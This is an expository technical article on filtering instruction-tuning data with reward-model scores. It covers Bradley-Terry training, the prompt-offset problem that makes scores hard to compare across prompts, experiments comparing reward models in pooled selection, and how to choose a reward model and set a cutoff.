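# Filtering instruction-tuning data with reward-model scores

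## Instruction tuning, reward models and the idea of filtering

Reward-model filtering is a way of cleaning the data on which developers fine-tune a language model. A model that has only learned to continue text from the web does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests, so developers train it further on examples of requests with suitable answers, a stage called instruction tuning. There are often hundreds of thousands of examples, too many for people to read, and some are bad. Developers therefore use a second model, the reward model, to give each example a score meant to reflect how much people would like the answer. They delete the lowest-scoring examples before training begins.

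Filtering with reward-model scores is easy to do and takes little compute. Whether it removes the right examples depends on what the scores measure, which depends on how the reward model was trained.

### Training examples and the supervised loss

An instruction-response pair is a training example made up of a prompt and the answer the model is to learn from. *MoDS* (Du, Zong and Zhang, 2023), an early paper on selecting such data, lists a few pairs with their reward-model scores. One pair, which scored 6.44, has a prompt for a simple definition of "economics" and an answer describing the study of how a society uses limited resources to make and distribute goods. Another, which scored −3.09, has a prompt for the value of 2³ + 3² and the answer 11, though the correct value is 17.

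Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the given answers to the given prompts. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when the token that actually comes next had a low probability:

loss(x, y) = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y_t is the answer's t-th token, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. The sum covers only the answer's tokens. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training that developers usually leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

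The formula shows why a defective answer does harm. Suppose the model gives "11" a probability of 0.02 after the arithmetic prompt. The loss is then about 3.9 (using natural logarithms), and training can reduce it to 0.7 by raising that probability to 0.5. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so training would push the model towards 17 in the same way if the dataset contained 17 instead. Because the same weights produce the answers to every other prompt, those answers may get worse too.

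In practice, the harm depends on the defect. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on partly incorrect data with the original GPT-4o. When 10% of the data was incorrect, technical performance and safety dropped sharply, and when less than half was correct, the models became thoroughly unreliable. Milder flaws seem to matter less. *Self-Instruct* (2022) used a language model to generate instruction data. An expert checked 200 of the examples and found that only 54% had a valid instruction, input and output. Most of the flawed examples still had the right format or were partly correct, and the paper argues that such examples can still teach a model to follow instructions.

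Damaged prompts can be fairly harmless too. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 80.6 on a grade-school maths test after training on clean instructions and 80.0 after training on instructions that had all been deliberately perturbed. This is consistent with the loss, which doesn't train the model to reproduce the prompt. A filter can therefore help most by catching bad answers.

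### What counts as noise

Developers who filter instruction data hope to remove several kinds of defect:

- answers that are empty, break off in the middle or repeat one phrase without end
- answers to a different question from the one in the prompt
- factual errors, wrong calculations and code that does not run
- prompts that nobody could make sense of, or that lack the text they refer to

Simple rules catch much of this, and recent pipelines apply them first. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, drops missing, empty and degenerate answers before the reward model scores anything. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) removes endless repetition by rule and uses specialised models to detect unnatural mixing of languages. For *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the Korean company Naver checked that code compiled and that answers were in the same language as their prompts. The reward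 model is needed for answers that are fluent and complete but wrong, unhelpful or irrelevant.

The effect of bad prompts on reward scores is less clear. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade the prompts in Tulu and SmolTalk, two large open collections of instruction data. The model rated about 10% of them "poor" or "very poor" because they lacked context or were unclear. In single-turn examples, answers to such prompts also tended to earn lower rewards, so a low score may reflect the prompt as much as the answer. But in one pair from *MoDS*, the prompt tells the model to assign a task to the design team, and the answer says the team now has the task. A text model cannot assign tasks, yet the pair scored −0.006, well above the pair with the wrong sum.

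### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect human preference. Most are language models with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which an annotator, either a person or another AI model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The preferred answer explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the rejected answer mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff".

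To get from choices to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j), where p_i and p_j are the two strengths. If each strength is written as e^r, with r free to take any value, the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j). The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Bradley-Terry training looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, and the loss for one comparison is

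−log σ( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) )

where x is the prompt, y_better is the answer the annotator preferred, y_worse is the other answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.

If both answers have the same score, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other answer's. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation and not a law of nature. Developers kept using it after it worked in early systems.

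Preference training uses the same kind of comparison to train the language model itself. Given two answers to a prompt, one marked as better, it makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, does this without a separate reward model.

### The filter and what it assumes

The filter itself takes four steps:

1. Score every instruction-response pair in the dataset with the reward model.
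2. Sort all the pairs by score on one scale, whatever their prompts.
3. Cut the list at a threshold, or at a fixed fraction from the bottom, and discard what lies below.
4. Train the language model on the rest with the ordinary supervised loss.

The fraction of pairs kept is the retention rate. With 100,000 pairs and a retention rate of 80%, the model trains on 80,000. This is a pooled cut because it compares pairs from many different prompts on a single scale.

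Discarding a pair is equivalent to setting its loss to zero. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines the filter this way, applying the usual loss to answers whose reward exceeds a threshold t and zero loss to all others. The paper also describes a softer variant, which keeps every answer but multiplies its loss by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the reward counts. With β set to 1, an answer that scores two points below another gets about a seventh of its weight. The threshold filter is easier to run and inspect, since it produces a list of discarded examples that someone can read.

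The pooled cut differs from best-of-n, another common use of reward models, in which developers sample n answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Best-of-n keeps every prompt, and the reward model only compares answers to the same prompt, as it was trained to do. The pooled cut usually has only one answer per prompt, so removing an answer also removes its prompt.

Filtering therefore requires more of the reward model than its training did. A low score has to reflect low quality, so an answer with a wrong sum must score low because the sum is wrong, not because the answer is short. Scores also have to be comparable across prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure this, since a pair of answers scored 5 and 3 has the same loss as a pair scored −3 and −5. In *Rufus-Air*, a current reward model gave negative scores even to the preferred answers of one well-known dataset.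 Finally, removing the lowest-scoring examples has to help more than the smaller dataset hurts, and the early evidence on this is mixed. When *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compared reward-filtered subsets with random subsets of the same size, filtering clearly improved some datasets and did much less for others.

These assumptions can fail separately. A reward model might correctly order the answers to each prompt but still score a decent proof below a pleasant reply to a greeting. Or it might correctly identify the worst examples in a dataset that is already clean enough that removing them helps little.

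### Where the practice came from

Interest in selecting instruction data grew in 2023, after an experiment called LIMA showed that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could be enough to make a model follow instructions well. People had chosen those examples by hand, and researchers began looking for ways to automate the selection.

In *Instruction Mining*, Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested a reward-model score as one of nine indicators of data quality. They mixed four data sources in random proportions to build 129 training sets, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each, and fitted a formula that predicts the resulting model's loss from the indicators. Higher reward scores went with lower loss, and the reward score was one of four indicators in the final formula. This gives some support to the idea that a low score means low quality, but the evidence concerns whole datasets.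 The sources differed in quality from the start, so the score may have distinguished between sources without distinguishing good examples from bad ones within a source.

*MoDS*, later the same year, filtered instruction-answer pairs with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project that collected human feedback on chatbot answers. Du and colleagues kept every pair that scored above 0 in Alpaca, a set of 52,002 machine-generated examples, and above 1 in a mixture of 214,526 examples from several sources. From these pairs, an algorithm picked instructions that differed as much as possible in meaning, and the researchers fine-tuned a first model on them. This model then answered all the prompts that had passed the filter, and the same reward model scored its answers. Prompts with low-scoring answers became candidates for the final training set, since the low scores suggested something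 the model could not yet do.

Du and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 pairs chosen in this way, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 graded it higher than a model trained on all 214,000. This result reflects the whole procedure, so it does not show what the reward filter would have achieved alone.

By 2024 the practice was established enough to get its own short section in a survey, *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Most of the section is about best-of-n and related methods. Cao, Lu and colleagues end it by warning that the quality of the filtered data depends heavily on the quality of the reward model.

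Filtering by model score is now routine in many pipelines. In their study of Tulu and SmolTalk, Djuhera and colleagues at first kept single-turn examples only if the prompt had the top rating and the reward was above the median. This reduced the share of some kinds of task. Requests for information fell to 12% of the data, from 25% and 20% in the two sources, and a Llama model trained on the filtered data did worse on a standard coding test than models trained on a sample of either source. The researchers then loosened the thresholds to restore some of the removed examples. Their final dataset was 14% smaller than Tulu and gave slightly better average results than Tulu or SmolTalk.

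Other pipelines have replaced the reward model with an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade each answer. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) used a small judge model to grade synthetic pairs from 1 to 5 and kept those that scored 4 or 5. Despite its name, the "reward gate" in *CuratorKIT* (2026), a data-curation toolkit, is an LLM judge with a threshold and involves no Bradley-Terry training.

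The survey's warning also applies to judges. For the audio model *Bagpiper* (2026), the developers kept examples with an average grade above 3. With one large language model as the judge, this threshold removed the lowest quarter of the data. A second judge graded nearly everything close to the top of the scale and would have removed nothing at the same threshold.

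## Choosing a reward model whose scores compare across prompts

Applying one score cutoff to examples from different prompts requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Bradley-Terry training does not ensure this, and the usual benchmarks do not measure it. In experiments, current reward models still select across prompts much better than chance, but how much better depends on the model and the data, so a developer has to test the model on the data to be filtered.

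### The prompt offset

Let r(x, y) be a reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. Now add a number c(x) to the score, where c(x) may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all answers to one prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

This number is the prompt offset. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to one prompt, and in that difference the offset cancels:

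r′(x, y_better) − r′(x, y_worse) = r(x, y_better) + c(x) − r(x, y_worse) − c(x) = r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse)

The loss is therefore the same for r and r′ for any c, as are the rankings within each prompt and every best-of-n choice. But a pooled cut also compares answers to different prompts x₁ and x₂, and the difference between those answers' scores changes by c(x₁) − c(x₂).

Suppose the answers to prompt A score 3.0 and 2.0, the answers to prompt B score 0.5 and −0.5, and the filter keeps the two highest-scoring answers.

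| Offset added to B | Scores for A | Scores for B | Answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0, 2.0 | 0.5, −0.5 | both answers to A |
| 3 | 3.0, 2.0 | 3.5, 2.5 | the better answer to each prompt |
| 5 | 3.0, 2.0 | 5.5, 4.5 | both answers to B |

The better answer scores one point higher in every row, so the loss is always 0.31 per comparison. Ordinary preference data cannot show which row is right.

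Instruction datasets make this worse because they usually have only one answer per prompt. For any ordering of the dataset, let t(x) be a score that would put the pair with prompt x in its place. Adding c(x) = t(x) − r(x, y) to the reward turns every score into t(x) and produces that ordering without changing the training loss. Every ranking of such a dataset is therefore equally good under the Bradley-Terry loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

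NVIDIA warns in the model card for *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* (2024) that a higher score means a better answer only if both answers are to the same prompt. It also mentions response filtering as a use. That fits the warning if the filter picks among several answers to one prompt, but not if it applies one cutoff across all prompts.

Developers who can generate several answers per prompt may not need to compare scores across prompts. *RAFT* (2023) fine-tunes on answers chosen by best-of-n, which makes it less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. But it replaces the dataset's answers with new ones and keeps every bad prompt, so developers who want to clean an existing dataset still have to deal with each prompt's offset in the scores.

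### Training signals that fix the level of the scores

The offset is free because of the kind of data the model learns from. If annotators instead grade each answer on a fixed scale, a reward model can learn to predict the grade, usually by minimising the squared error. For n answers to one prompt with scores r_j and ratings h_j, let e_j = r_j − h_j be the errors and ē their mean. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

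(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Here r̄ and h̄ are the prompt's mean score and mean rating. The first part measures errors in the gaps between answers, so an offset doesn't affect it. The second part penalises any difference between the mean score and the mean rating. If annotators rated the two answers to prompt B at 4 and 3, scores of 0.5 and −0.5 would have the right gap but would both be 3.5 too low. The first part would be zero and the second 3.5², or 12.25. Regression would raise both scores by 3.5, while Bradley-Terry training would not correct the offset.

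*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a model with small squared error on individual scores also has small error on pairwise preferences. The reverse is false, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes the predicted ratings but not the comparisons between responses. In principle, ratings are therefore more informative than comparisons for applying one cutoff across all prompts, though people disagree about ratings and may use the same scale differently.

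Ordinal regression treats ratings as ordered categories without assuming equal steps between them. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a reward model on real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model sorted the user's next message after each answer into one of five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Dropping the neutral level left about 186,000 answers, labeled from 1 to 4.

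For each answer, the WildReward model estimates three probabilities: that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the ordinary classification loss summed over these three yes-or-no questions, and the score is

R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, the model's expected label. Shifting all the scores for one prompt would require changing these probabilities, which would change the loss.

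Peng and colleagues also tested whether WildReward's scores compare across prompts. They took 948 answers from conversations outside the training data, labelled each one positive or negative based on the user's reaction, and measured how often a positive answer scored above a negative one, usually from a different conversation. WildReward did much better than reward models trained on pairs of answers. The test somewhat favours WildReward, because its training labels came from the same source as the test labels and were produced in much the same way.

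User reactions can also be misleading, because users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers used a language model to find such cases, and it corrected about 572 labels. Without this step, the share of test cases in which the smaller WildReward model preferred the correct refusal fell from 90% to 29%. Such errors are especially bad for a pooled cut because they lower the scores of a whole class of prompts.

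Pairwise data can also fix the offset if it includes comparisons between answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the theory doesn't require the two answers in a comparison to share a prompt. If an annotator prefers an answer to prompt A over an answer to prompt B, the loss for that comparison contains c(A) − c(B), so the offsets no longer cancel.

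Sun and colleagues argue that comparing answers to different prompts could produce cleaner labels than comparing answers to the same prompt. In their model, annotators make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality, and answers to different prompts differ more on average. In one worked example, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. The argument depends on people being able to compare a poem with a tax calculation as reliably as two poems, which seems doubtful.

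### An early case for using pairwise scores anyway

In 2023, Meta trained the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models on pairs of answers, and concluded that their scores were still a reasonable measure of an individual answer. It had asked three annotators to grade answers on a seven-point scale, and found the scores well calibrated overall against those grades.

Meta's researchers relied on scores being comparable across prompts during training. A separate safety reward model scored each answer, and the researchers used a single threshold of 0.15 to catch unsafe ones. On Meta's own test set, 89% of the flagged answers were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers.

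This is evidence against the view that pairwise scores mean nothing across prompts. But calibration is an average over many prompts, so scores can rise with human grades overall even when some prompts are scored a point too high and others a point too low. These errors partly cancel in the average, but they still affect which pairs a filter discards. Finding out how much they matter requires running the selection and checking the quality of what it keeps.

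### How well current reward models select across prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran this test in *Poolwise*. They score a whole pool of human-rated answers with a reward model, keep a fixed fraction with the highest scores, and take the mean human rating of the kept answers as the result. The mean rating of the entire pool is what random selection would achieve, and sorting by the human ratings themselves gives the best possible result.

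The main pool came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4. The pool had 378 prompts with four answers each, or 1,512 answers, and one annotator rated each answer. The procedure kept 30% of the answers, or 454. Random selection gave a mean rating of 2.83, and the best possible selection gave 3.73.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. The last two columns of the table concern an attempt, described below, to remove the prompt offset.

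| Reward model | Training signal | Mean rating of kept answers | Change after subtracting a baseline | Kept answers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
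| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

All six models achieved between two fifths and just over half of the possible improvement over random selection. The three trained on ratings did better than the others, as the theory would suggest, but the differences are small, and two of the three (ArmoRM and DPA) had used HelpSteer ratings in their training.

Other kinds of scorer performed similarly. WildReward selected answers with a mean rating of 3.24, so training it to give comparable scores across prompts brought no visible advantage here. Two commercial LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, reached 3.23 and 3.26 when the researchers averaged ten grades per answer.

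Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined why the models' selections had lower quality than the best possible selection. They kept each model's within-prompt ranking and calculated the best result from choosing only how many answers to take from each prompt. This would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points, and correcting the within-prompt rankings as well would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06. So about nine tenths of the shortfall came from taking the wrong number of answers from each prompt. Part of that is unavoidable, since the calculation uses the ratings with hindsight and a single annotator's ratings are noisy.

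The scores also varied more between prompts than the human ratings did. The study measured this with the between-prompt variance share, the fraction of variation in scores that lies between prompts. This share is close to 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike in score than answers to different prompts, and 1 if all answers to the same prompt have the same score. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset with two answers per prompt, the six models' scores had shares of 0.34 to 0.64. The human ratings of the same answers had a share of −0.01, effectively zero because the estimate can fall slightly below it.

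The gap was smaller on HelpSteer itself, where eighteen scorers had shares of 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings. Noise in the ratings hides some of the real variation between prompts, and correcting for it raised the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how noisy the raters were.

A high share suggests that some of the variation between prompts is arbitrary, but the share is a poor guide for choosing a model. Stretching the top of the score scale can change the share without changing which answers the filter keeps. ArmoRM had a higher share than URM on HelpSteer2 (0.51 against 0.34) but made the better selection on HelpSteer.

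### Training on the correct prompt means

The six models differ in size of dataset, base model and much else, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training signal. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore trained their own small reward models, using the split of the squared error into two parts. All versions learned the rating gaps between answers to the same prompt. They differed in the second part, which ties a prompt's mean score to its mean rating:

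- one version used the correct mean rating for each prompt
- another used mean ratings shuffled among the prompts
- the last left this part out, so the offset was free, as it is in Bradley-Terry training

The researchers trained each version on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated answers, using two model sizes and five random seeds. They then tested the models on 1,123 other prompts, again keeping 30%. Within-prompt accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a model put in the same order as the human ratings.

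| Model size | Prompt means in training | Mean rating of kept answers | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | none | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | none | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the models trained without prompt means ranked answers to the same prompt most accurately, but for every seed they selected worse answers than the models with correct means. Random selection would have given 2.85 on these prompts, so at the larger size correct means increased the gain over random selection by nearly a third. Someone choosing among these models by within-prompt accuracy, which most reward-model benchmarks measure, would have picked the wrong one for a pooled cut.

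In another experiment, the researchers trained on preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and added a Bradley-Terry model to the comparison. On the original pool of 378 prompts, the larger model with correct means selected answers rated 3.22 on average, compared with 3.04 for the Bradley-Terry model. The two were almost equally good at picking the best of four answers to one prompt, so the difference came mainly from comparing answers across prompts.

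The free offset does not explain the whole 0.18-point gap, though. A regression model without prompt means had an equally free offset and reached 3.16. Bradley-Terry training improved only slightly when the loss also accounted for the size of the rating difference. The regression and Bradley-Terry models also used different training settings, so the reason for the rest of the gap is unclear.

### Subtracting a prompt baseline

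If the offset is arbitrary, an obvious remedy is to estimate it and subtract it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write twelve new answers to each HelpSteer prompt. They scored these answers with the reward model and subtracted each prompt's average from the scores of its original answers. An answer then ranked high only if it scored higher than typical answers to the same prompt. Rankings within a prompt did not change, because the same number was subtracted from every original answer's score.

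Subtracting the baseline lowered the mean rating of the kept answers for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. With Skywork-Reward-V2, it replaced half of the kept answers. The new answers had a mean rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced. Because only half of the answers changed, the overall mean fell by half of that difference, which is the 0.33 points in the table. The mean rating fell at every retention rate from 10% to 70%, and for five of the six models it fell most at 10%.

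The new answers may have been a poor baseline because they were two to three times as long as the originals, but a baseline from the other rated answers to the same prompt also lowered quality, by 0.14 to 0.21 points. When the researchers subtracted only a fraction of the baseline, chosen using separate prompts, the best fraction was almost always zero. Subtracting a baseline also lowered quality with WildReward and the two LLM judges.

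The result mostly held for other tasks. On instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the share of selected answers that followed all the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, scored by how many of the important facts they included, five of the six models selected worse summaries. The effect was clear for four of them, and ArmoRM's selection hardly changed.

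### Why a free offset can still be useful

Subtracting a baseline removes real differences in quality between prompts along with the offset c(x), so it can do harm even if the loss leaves c(x) completely free.

Subtracting each prompt's mean score can make filtering worse when prompts differ in the quality of their answers, even if the reward model's scores are perfect. Suppose such a model scores the four answers to one prompt 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the four answers to another 2, 2, 1 and 1. Keeping the top half of the eight answers selects all four from the first prompt, with an average score of 3.5. After subtraction, both sets of scores become 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the filter keeps the two better answers to each prompt, and their average original score is 3.0.

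The average score of a real reward model contains both this useful information and an arbitrary part. The HelpSteer results suggest that the useful part is substantial. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared a model's mean score for half of the answers with the human ratings of the other half. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.31, not far below the correlation of 0.38 between human ratings of the two halves.

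The prompt-level baseline was sometimes more useful for selection than the rest of the score. For the two Skywork models, selecting on the baseline alone gave mean ratings of 3.05 and 3.15, while selecting on the score minus the baseline gave about 2.94 for both.

Much of this information depends on the model reading the prompt. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one general instruction, answers to the same original prompt still scored similarly, perhaps because they shared a topic and style. But the correlation between prompts' mean scores and mean human ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

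Bradley-Terry training can produce scores that compare across prompts even though its loss does not require this, probably because a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt and so cannot have a separate offset for each one. If it learns that wrong sums and missing steps lower the score within one prompt, they will tend to lower it for other prompts too. Sun and colleagues use a similar idea when they treat the reward as a single function of the text and prove that, with enough comparisons, the learned scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant. However, their guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that annotators compared. If annotators never compare answers to different prompts, training is still likely to produce scores that compare across prompts, but it is not guaranteed to.

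The usefulness of differences in score levels across prompts also depends on the data. In HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly differed between prompts, so subtracting a baseline, the score of the other answer to the same prompt, removed little real information. This slightly improved the overall correlation with human ratings for four of the six models, but did not improve any model's selection at 30% retention.

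Low scores for a prompt can mean that the answers are bad, that the task is difficult, or that the reward model marks down that kind of prompt. This complicates filtering for anyone who wants to keep hard prompts. On HelpSteer2, for example, scores were lower for longer prompts although human ratings barely changed. Keeping the raw scores preserves these effects along with the useful information.

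### Testing candidates on a rated sample

The standard benchmarks are reasonable for shortlisting reward models. RewardBench, one of the best known, checks whether a model gives the higher score to the better of two answers to the same prompt. WildReward gets 86% of these comparisons right and Skywork-Reward-Llama gets 93%, yet both selected answers with a mean rating of 3.24 in the pooled test. ArmoRM scores 90% on RewardBench and made a better selection than either.

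The final choice should rest on a sample of the data that the developer intends to filter:

1. Draw a few hundred or more instruction-response pairs at random, without looking at their scores.
2. Ask people to rate every answer on a fixed scale. They should judge each answer separately, since seeing two answers side by side may lead them to grade one relative to the other.
3. Score the sample with each candidate model and apply the planned retention rate.
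4. Compare the mean rating of the kept answers with the mean of the whole sample, which is what random selection would give, and with the result of sorting by the ratings.
5. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the prompts to see how much the results vary.

At high retention rates, it is better to look at the discarded answers. If q is the retention rate, the means are related by

kept mean − sample mean = ((1 − q) / q) × (sample mean − discarded mean)

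With q = 0.8 the factor is one quarter, so if the discarded answers average one point below the sample mean, the kept answers average only 0.25 points above it. A filter that works well can therefore look almost useless if it is judged only by the mean of the kept answers.

If the sample includes several answers per prompt, the developer can also measure within-prompt accuracy. A model that orders answers well within each prompt but selects poorly from the pool probably has an offset problem, though it may still be a good choice for best-of-n. Subtracting a baseline is worthwhile only if the same rated sample shows that it helps. In the HelpSteer tests, even formulas that weighted the baseline and the remainder separately did not clearly beat the raw score. The researchers fitted those weights on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half.

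A sample like this can rule out a bad reward model more easily than rank good ones. Even with 1,512 rated answers, the 95% intervals for the losses from subtracting a baseline were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points wide, while the best and worst of the six models were only 0.13 points apart. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also chose among nine scorers using half of the prompts, tested the choice on the other half, then swapped the halves. Choosing by the quality of the pooled selection gave answers rated 0.04 points higher than choosing by within-prompt accuracy. But both rules picked the same model in one of the two rounds, and the advantage disappeared when they left out prompts whose four answers all had the same rating.

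Prompts whose answers are all equally good or equally bad can't be used to measure within-prompt accuracy, because there is no better answer to pick. A rated sample should still include them, because a filter that applies one score cutoff across all prompts should keep all the answers if they are good and drop them all if they are bad.

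## Deciding what to discard and where to cut

After choosing a reward model, a developer has to decide what to remove when an example scores low and where to set the threshold. The basic filter deletes the whole instruction-response pair and applies one score threshold to all the data. Other choices can keep many good examples that the basic filter would delete, and some prevent the filter from removing most examples of one kind of task.

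### Replacing an answer, deleting a pair or dropping a prompt

A reward model scores a prompt and an answer together, but often only one of them is bad. In the pair from *MoDS* with the wrong sum, the prompt is fine, and almost any current model would give the correct answer, 17. The developer could keep the prompt and get a new answer, either from a stronger model or by best-of-n sampling, instead of deleting the pair.

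Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so the prompt offset does not affect it. The original answer can be one of the candidates, and is then replaced only if a new answer scores higher. Most of the compute goes to generation. If 20,000 of 100,000 pairs score low and n is 8, a model has to write 160,000 answers. The new answers also bring in the habits of the model that wrote them, which matters if the dataset was meant to be written by people.

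Deleting a prompt-response pair takes no extra work and removes bad prompts along with bad answers. It makes most sense when many prompts are defective, or when the dataset is so large that other prompts cover the same tasks.

Developers can also judge the prompt without an answer. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zhipu AI used a classifier to do this for its ChatGLM chat models. The classifier checked whether each prompt's intention was clear, whether the text made sense and whether a model could answer it. The paper's examples of bad prompts include "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" and a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number.

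Next, the model wrote several answers to each remaining prompt, and the researchers dropped prompts whose reward scores had a variance below a set threshold. They were preparing data for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from differences between the rewards of its own answers, so it learns little from a prompt whose answers all score the same. Dropping such prompts would be a mistake for supervised fine-tuning, because a prompt with eight equally good answers still provides one good example.

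If every answer to a prompt scores low, the prompt may be bad or the task may be hard. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) treats low scores as a sign of difficulty. It scores small models' solutions to maths questions with a process reward model, which grades the individual steps, and uses the questions on which each model scores low as the starting point for further training. The scores identified difficult questions with 78% accuracy, and simpler checks, such as whether five sampled answers agreed, did about as well.

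Having a strong model answer a sample of the low-scoring prompts can help identify why the original answers scored low. For example, if the original answer scores −3 and the new answers score between 2 and 4, the original was probably bad, and replacing it is better than deleting the pair. If the new answers also score around −3, the cause can't be determined from the scores, so someone has to read the prompt.

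### A fixed score or a percentile

The cutoff can be a fixed score, such as 0, or a percentile, such as the 20th. In principle a fixed cutoff makes more sense, since it should remove little from a clean dataset and a lot from a dirty one, while a percentile cutoff removes the same fraction from both. If only 2% of a dataset is defective, at least 90% of the examples in the lowest-scoring 20% are good.

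A fixed cutoff is a problem because the number has no standard meaning. A cutoff chosen for one reward model does not carry over to another. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, warns that their score ranges may differ widely and are not apparent, and it converts scores to ranks before comparing how different models rate the same answers. Even with a single reward model, *MoDS* used a cutoff of 0 for one dataset and 1 for another.

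Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how well a fixed score cutoff transfers between datasets. They split the HelpSteer prompts into halves, found the score that kept 30% of the answers in one half, and applied it to the other half and to HelpSteer2. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, which gives the ranges in the table. Ratings run from 0 to 4.

| Reward model | Kept in the other half | Kept in HelpSteer2 | Mean rating of kept answers, original half | Mean rating of kept answers, HelpSteer2 |
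|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26–33% | 46–49% | 3.23–3.33 | 3.32–3.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 32–33% | 3.17–3.30 | 3.39 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 30–31% | 49–50% | 3.17–3.23 | 3.25 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 26–35% | 54–57% | 3.31–3.38 | 3.29 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 27–32% | 58–60% | 3.28–3.29 | 3.34–3.37 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 29–34% | 54–57% | 3.31–3.32 | 3.19–3.21 |

The cut kept 26% to 35% of the data within HelpSteer. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% with five of the six models, up to twice the intended amount. A threshold chosen on one dataset therefore can't be expected to give a similar retention rate on the other.

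But the mean ratings hardly changed. With URM, the threshold kept twice as many answers, and their mean rating was slightly higher. HelpSteer2 may simply contain more good answers, in which case keeping more of them was right. The fixed score did keep more bad answers. Those rated below 2 made up at most 3% of the kept answers in the original half and between 3% and 9% in HelpSteer2. The comparison is rough because different annotators rated the two datasets under different rules.

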